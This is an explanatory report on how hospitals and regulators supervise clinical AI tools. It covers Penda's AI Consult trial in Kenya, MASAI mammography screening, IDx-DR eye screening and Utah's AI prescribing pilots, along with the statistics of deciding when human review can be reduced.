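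In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs in the background. When a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or medications, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

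- A green tick means that it has no concerns.
- A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

Penda had to decide when alerts should appear and which problems deserved a red one. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, warranted a red alert. Penda relaxed the rule for gaps in the patient's history because they set off so many alerts. The green tick was useful because without it clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming.

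Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed a sample of 5,666 records. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about one diagnostic error avoided every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided every 14.

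OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study. Its staff co-wrote the paper, helped analyse the results and chose the reviewing physicians. The reviewers did not know who had the tool, which limits the bias this could cause. A bigger weakness is that they judged written records, which AI Consult could improve without improving the care. Among patients reached by phone about a week later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. The Kenyan randomised trial did not establish that patients did better either.

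The alerts took time to deal with. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, a network with 1,000 visits a day would need about 57 more hours of clinicians' time each day.

Installing the software was not enough to get clinicians to resolve its alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious ("red") alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group, whose alerts were hidden. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group.

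### Spending review time where the errors are

A similar approach could help clinicians who check an AI's outputs. Suppose a department's clinicians have 500 minutes to review 1,000 outputs, 30 of which are wrong. They could give every output 30 seconds, or give the 200 least certain outputs 150 seconds each.

| Plan | Errors among the outputs reviewed | Share of those caught | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
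| Review all 1,000 for 30 seconds | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Review the 200 least certain, which hold 70% of errors | 21 | 80% | About 17 |
| Review the 200 least certain, which hold 30% of errors | 9 | 80% | About 7 |

Reviewing the least certain fifth of outputs finds more errors than glancing at all of them only if that fifth contains more than half of the errors. If uncertainty predicts errors only weakly, the department would do better to glance at everything. The catch rates behind this threshold are invented, so a real department would have to measure its own.

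A hospital needs to check a signal separately for each task, because its quality can vary. When AI Consult's final rating of the diagnosis was red, reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits, compared with 35% for yellow and 21% for green. The rating was therefore a useful warning when it was red, but errors were still common when it was green. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 29% for red, 33% for yellow and 31% for green, so the colour didn't help to find errors.

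The department in the example also needs to keep checking some outputs that the signal rates as safe. In each batch, it could review 180 uncertain outputs and 20 chosen at random from the rest. After 50 batches, it would have sampled 1,000 supposedly safe outputs. These would contain roughly 11 errors if the signal was good and 26 if it was poor, a difference large enough to suggest which plan to use.

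### What the hospital has to provide

The hospital largely determines whether supervisors have the knowledge, time, authority and practical means they need. Before a tool affects care, the hospital should test it on its own patients. Penda's staff audited 100 responses from the first version of AI Consult and found none unsafe. This was reassuring, but an audit of that size could miss a problem that affects up to 3% of responses, which would mean up to 30 unsafe responses a day if the tool gave 1,000.

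Running the tool silently at first allows a much larger check, but it raises an ethical problem because clinicians can't act on alerts they don't see. AI Consult ran silently for the control group, and in one visit the clinician never saw its several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain, who later died. A hospital should decide in advance how long silent testing will last and whether someone will review the most serious alerts in the meantime.

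Testing should cover the display as well as the model. Early in the rollout of AI Consult, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had generated red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The alerts did not always appear at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

Staff schedules have to include time for review. The 500 minutes in the example are more than a full working day. If a hospital adds that work without removing other work, clinicians will probably spend less than 30 seconds on each output.

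Clinicians also need to be able to override the tool without being penalised. Penda told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. This probably encouraged some to take good advice more seriously, but it could discourage justified overrides. One clinician complained about getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Penda's comparison would count such an override against the clinician. A fairer comparison would leave out overrides that a colleague had reviewed and found reasonable.

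Any Penda staff member can report a safety concern, and staff filed 12 reports during the ten-week study. Reviewers asked whether AI Consult had contributed to the problem, whether its advice could have prevented it, and whether the clinician had seen and followed that advice. They found no case in which the advice caused harm. In six cases, following the tool's alerts might have prevented harm or a lapse in care. Hospitals could add these questions to their incident forms.

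Finally, someone at the hospital needs the authority to switch the tool off at any hour, without waiting for the vendor. The University of Michigan could silence its sepsis alerts in 2020 because nurses could still watch for sepsis themselves. A department that cuts staff because of a tool may be unable to do without it, so before making the cuts it needs a plan for covering the work if the tool is switched off.

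### Why an override rate means little

Hospitals can easily count overrides, but the count is useful only if they know which overrides were right. Suppose two hospitals use a tool that answers yes or no and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians at each hospital override it 100 times.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Right outputs overridden | 20 | 90 |
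| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Total errors after review | 40 | 180 |

Hospitals A and B both have an override rate of 10%. Supervision removes more than half of the errors at Hospital A but nearly doubles them at Hospital B, where clinicians would have done just as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The same problem affects alerts. Korom and colleagues point out that an unresolved red alert could mean that the clinician did not see it, did not read it or had a good reason to disagree. Trying to reduce the number of unresolved alerts can also teach clinicians to do whatever clears the alert. Physicians who reviewed the Kenyan records found that treatment errors fell by 13%, while LLM reviewers found a fall of between 19% and 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that an LLM would rate highly.

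A hospital can find out which overrides were right by comparing a random sample of them with later evidence, such as a biopsy result, or with the judgement of an expert who does not know what the AI recommended. It should also sample accepted outputs. If Hospital B checked only its overrides, it would miss the 90 wrong outputs that its clinicians accepted.

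## When can supervision safely be reduced?

A clinician does not need to review every output if the task is narrow, mistakes do little lasting harm, and someone has measured how often the system is wrong in the patients it will serve. Screening for diabetic eye disease nearly meets these conditions. Breast screening has the strongest evidence, though a radiologist still reads every mammogram. In Utah, two companies plan to let AI prescribe without prior review after as few as 100 patients, which is too few to rule out rare but serious mistakes.

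Supervision can be reduced by degrees. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, describe five levels of autonomy:

- A0: the system provides information.
- A1: it gives advice.
- A2: it prepares an action, such as a prescription, and a person authorises it for that patient.
- A3: it acts within set limits, without anyone authorising the individual case.
- A4: it manages care over time and adapts as it goes.

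A level applies to one task in one workflow, so the same software might need approval to prescribe a tablet but not a cream. The biggest change for patients comes between A2 and A3, when the system starts acting without a clinician seeing the case first.

### Eye screening without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

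The FDA reviewed retinal images from 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild diabetic retinopathy, missing about one in eight, and 89.5% of those who did not.

That is tolerable partly because a specialist examines anyone the software flags, so a false alarm usually just leads to an extra visit. Someone with missed disease should have another test a year later. The FDA also advised against using the device during pregnancy, when the disease can progress very quickly, or in people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

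Whether supervision can safely be reduced also depends on what care patients would otherwise get. When the FDA authorised the device, it said that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. Suppose 100 people have the disease. If only half of them see a specialist, and specialists catch every case, they find 50. If a primary care clinic tests all 100 with the software, it finds about 87. The benefit depends on those patients then seeing a specialist, and it would disappear in a health system where nearly everyone already has a yearly eye examination.

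### One radiologist instead of two

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial tested whether AI software could identify which mammograms needed two readers. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also used the software as decision support.

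The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. If dropping the second reader made radiologists miss dangerous cancers, interval cancers should have become more common. The table combines these results, as reported by HealthDay (2026) and Diagnostic Imaging (2026), with earlier detection figures from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

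| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (about 82 women, compared with 93 in the other group), but this could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with anything from roughly 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its goal of showing that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse, but it did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

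The rise in sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so it rises when radiologists find more cancers, even if interval cancers don't fall. Most of the increase came from finding more cancers, since screening with AI found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000.

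Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra detection was a real benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow slowly, so only longer follow-up can show whether detecting them was a benefit.

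Radiologists in MASAI did 44% fewer readings because about 90% of mammograms went to one reader. But MASAI is not evidence for removing the last radiologist. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to providing that evidence. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists in that study (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

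A hospital cannot simply copy MASAI's rule, because the meaning of a score can change with the software version and the local data. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, which in a later comparison gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The newer version would leave half as many of these cancers to a single reader. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI in the background at 12 NHS sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the data differed from those in earlier tests.

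### Ruling out prostate cancer

The proposed prostate system examined in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* would reduce supervision further than MASAI did. The software would sort MRI scans into confident negatives, less confident negatives and likely significant cancers. Radiologists would read only the last two groups, and the software's result would be the final diagnosis for the confident negatives.

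The paper is a legal analysis and has no data on how well the system performs. It cites earlier research in which this kind of triage reduced radiologists' workload by 12.5%. If the software cleared that share of scans, 125 of every 1,000 would go unread. To be 95% confident that the software misses a significant cancer in fewer than 1% of the scans it clears, researchers would need about 300 cleared scans with no misses. Getting that many cleared scans would take about 2,400 patients.

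They would also have to find out which patients had cancer. Doctors rarely biopsy a patient whose scan looks clear, so a missed cancer might go undetected for years. Radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared scans to get an answer sooner, but this would not reveal cancers that they and the software both tend to miss. The case for letting this software issue final diagnoses is therefore much weaker than for autonomous eye screening.

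### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing AI that treats patients as well as screening them. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report for *Becker's Hospital Review*, describes how the state approved an AI system from Nolla Health to write new prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians review its work in three stages:

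1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

The AI can choose only from a short list of approved topical treatments. The pilot is open to adults, excludes severe acne and runs until October 2027. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. The state's contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) does not endorse the technology and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

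An older pilot in Utah covers far more drugs. Since January 2026, people there have been able to ask Doctronic's AI to renew about 190 medications for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. Physicians are due to approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, then review the next 1,000 retrospectively. In November, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a practitioner was still authorising every request.

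Early results leave a lot unclear. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes data that journalists obtained from the state, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The agreement figure is more informative about the AI than the lack of adverse events, because doctors could stop a bad renewal before it reached the patient.

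In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. That is more than 2% if physicians reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, or about 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. A state that wants to loosen review needs to know which rate is correct.

A high agreement rate could also hide errors that the AI and the reviewing physician both make. Some of the drugs, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, require blood tests for safe use. According to an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, public documents do not show that the AI has access to test results or doctors' notes. If the physician does not have access to them either, both may approve the same unsafe renewal.

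Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the pilot in April, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. According to an early update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious incident after about three months, and the company had rated its disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But the office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients.

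In November, the same office posted a draft law that would define "meaningful review". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that a clinician would have to assess each output before it reached the patient and have the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or giving the clinician too little time would not count. By this definition, Nolla's AI would operate without meaningful review from its 101st patient. The draft would allow such systems only under a temporary agreement with the state, and patients could sue the companies that control the systems for malpractice.

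Leaving a clinician's name on a decision they did not make can make it unclear who decided. In the later phases of Doctronic's pilot, the AI would decide alone but a company physician would still be listed as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026). Doctronic has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes.

### What 100 cases without an error show

Suppose physicians find no errors in the AI's first 100 prescriptions. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)^100. That probability is about 5% when *p* is 3%, so the result rules out error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For *n* cases without an error, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

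This assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles.

| Cases with no error found | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers catch every error | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Reviewers can catch fewer than the assumed half of errors. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, mammogram readers found only 39% of the cancers that their AI tool had missed. Reviewing more cases will not help if reviewers cannot see a type of error, such as one that only a blood test would reveal.

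Even perfect reviewers would probably miss a rare danger, because it might not arise in the cases they review. A mistake that affects one prescription in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 and a 39% chance in the first 500. If the service later treated 100,000 people, the mistake would affect about 100 of them.

The limits also apply only to patients and drugs like those in the sample. Doctronic's 250 requests cover a group of medicines. If 10 of those requests were for one drug, and the AI handled all 10 correctly, its error rate for that drug could still be as high as 26%.

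At Nolla's reported agreement rate, physicians would disagree with about four of the AI's first 100 prescriptions. Some of these disagreements would reflect preference, but if all four were errors, the true error rate could be about 9%. A regulator therefore needs to set not only the number of patients, but also how many minor errors it will accept and which serious errors would stop the AI from moving to the next stage.

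Checking a weekly sample can take weeks to reveal a new fault. If the AI writes 500 prescriptions a week, physicians check 20 of them, and an update causes a mistake in 1%, the physicians have about an 18% chance of seeing the mistake in any one week. On average, they would first see it after five or six weeks, by which time about 27 patients would have received a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but probably not for a heart drug.

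### Criteria for loosening review

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked in Tanner's report whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and said nobody knows. No single figure could be right for every system, because the acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error does and on the care patients would get without the system.

| | Harm from a mistake | Narrowness of the task | When mistakes show | Measured performance | Usual alternative |
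|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Delayed treatment, possible loss of sight | One disease | Often at the next yearly test | Study of 900 patients | Often no examination |
| Mammography with one reader | Delayed cancer diagnosis | One disease, and a radiologist still reads | Up to about two years | Large randomised trial | Two radiologists |
| Prostate rule-out | Delayed cancer diagnosis | One disease | Possibly years | None for the proposed system | A radiologist |
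| New acne prescriptions | Usually mild and reversible | A short list of skin treatments | Usually days or weeks | 96% agreement, reported by the company | An appointment, or no treatment |
| Prescription renewals | From trivial to dangerous | About 190 drugs | Varies by drug | 97% agreement, reported by the company | An appointment, or a gap in treatment |

Severity should come first, because it determines how much evidence the other criteria require. A 1% error rate might be fine if an error means a rash that clears when the patient stops using a cream, but not if it means a missed cancer. Reversibility matters only if someone discovers the mistake in time to reverse it, so slow feedback is a reason to keep reviewing the AI's output before anyone acts on it, even when errors are rare.

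Evidence is easier to gather for a narrow task. Five hundred acne cases provide quite a lot of evidence about a handful of creams, but 500 renewals spread over 190 drugs provide very little about most of them. Utah could let Doctronic's AI renew a few low-risk drugs on its own while doctors still approved those that need blood tests. This would fit Liu and Liu's view that autonomy belongs to a particular task rather than the whole product.

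The hospital should also measure whether its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. A high rate of agreement with the AI is a poor reason to remove reviewers who regularly stop dangerous mistakes.

An AI's permission to act alone should be easy to withdraw. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an AI's authority when the conditions that justified it no longer hold. After an update like the one to the mammography software, the arrival of a new group of patients, or a serious error in the weekly sample, the hospital should return the system to closer review until staff have tested it again. The hospital therefore has to keep enough clinicians to take the work back.

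### Where clinicians are scarce

The strongest case for earlier autonomy is that waiting for better evidence can also harm patients. Someone who cannot get an appointment may run out of blood pressure tablets, and an AI that makes occasional mistakes could be safer than a gap in treatment. Utah's AI policy office said that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. In April, the state approved a second pilot of AI prescription renewals, this one from Legion Health for psychiatric drugs. It is limited to stable patients who already have a treatment plan with a psychiatrist, and the AI cannot change doses or handle controlled substances.

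Suppose 10% of patients stop taking a drug because they cannot renew it. An AI that prevented these gaps in treatment but renewed the drug inappropriately for 1% of patients would do more good than harm, unless an inappropriate renewal was at least 10 times as harmful as a gap.

However, a shortage of doctors also leaves fewer people to notice when something goes wrong. A patient with no regular doctor may have no recent blood tests for the AI to use, and nobody to recognise a side effect. A prescription renewal can also be the only reason a patient sees a doctor, so an AI that makes renewals easier could still leave the patient with worse care. Alan Smith, who chairs the Medical Licensing Board, told the Associated Press that a patient's medical history or situation has often changed after six months.

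Some people who use these services already have access to a doctor. Utah's acne pilot is open to adults across the state, including people who could easily see a dermatologist. For them, the service should be compared with a dermatologist's care, so a shortage of doctors does not justify a higher error rate.

Temporary exceptions can also grow. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford law professor Michelle Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low risk but warns of "scope creep", in which approval for one use of AI soon leads to many more. Extending an AI's authority might also be cheaper for a government than recruiting clinicians.

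A shortage of clinicians can justify accepting more uncertainty about a low-risk task, but only for patients who would otherwise go without care. A state that relies on this argument should ask each user whether they could have seen a clinician, and later check with a sample of them whether they received treatment they would otherwise have missed. It should also pay for a clinician whom patients can reach when the AI refuses a request or a treatment causes problems. One clinician could support many more patients this way than by approving every prescription.
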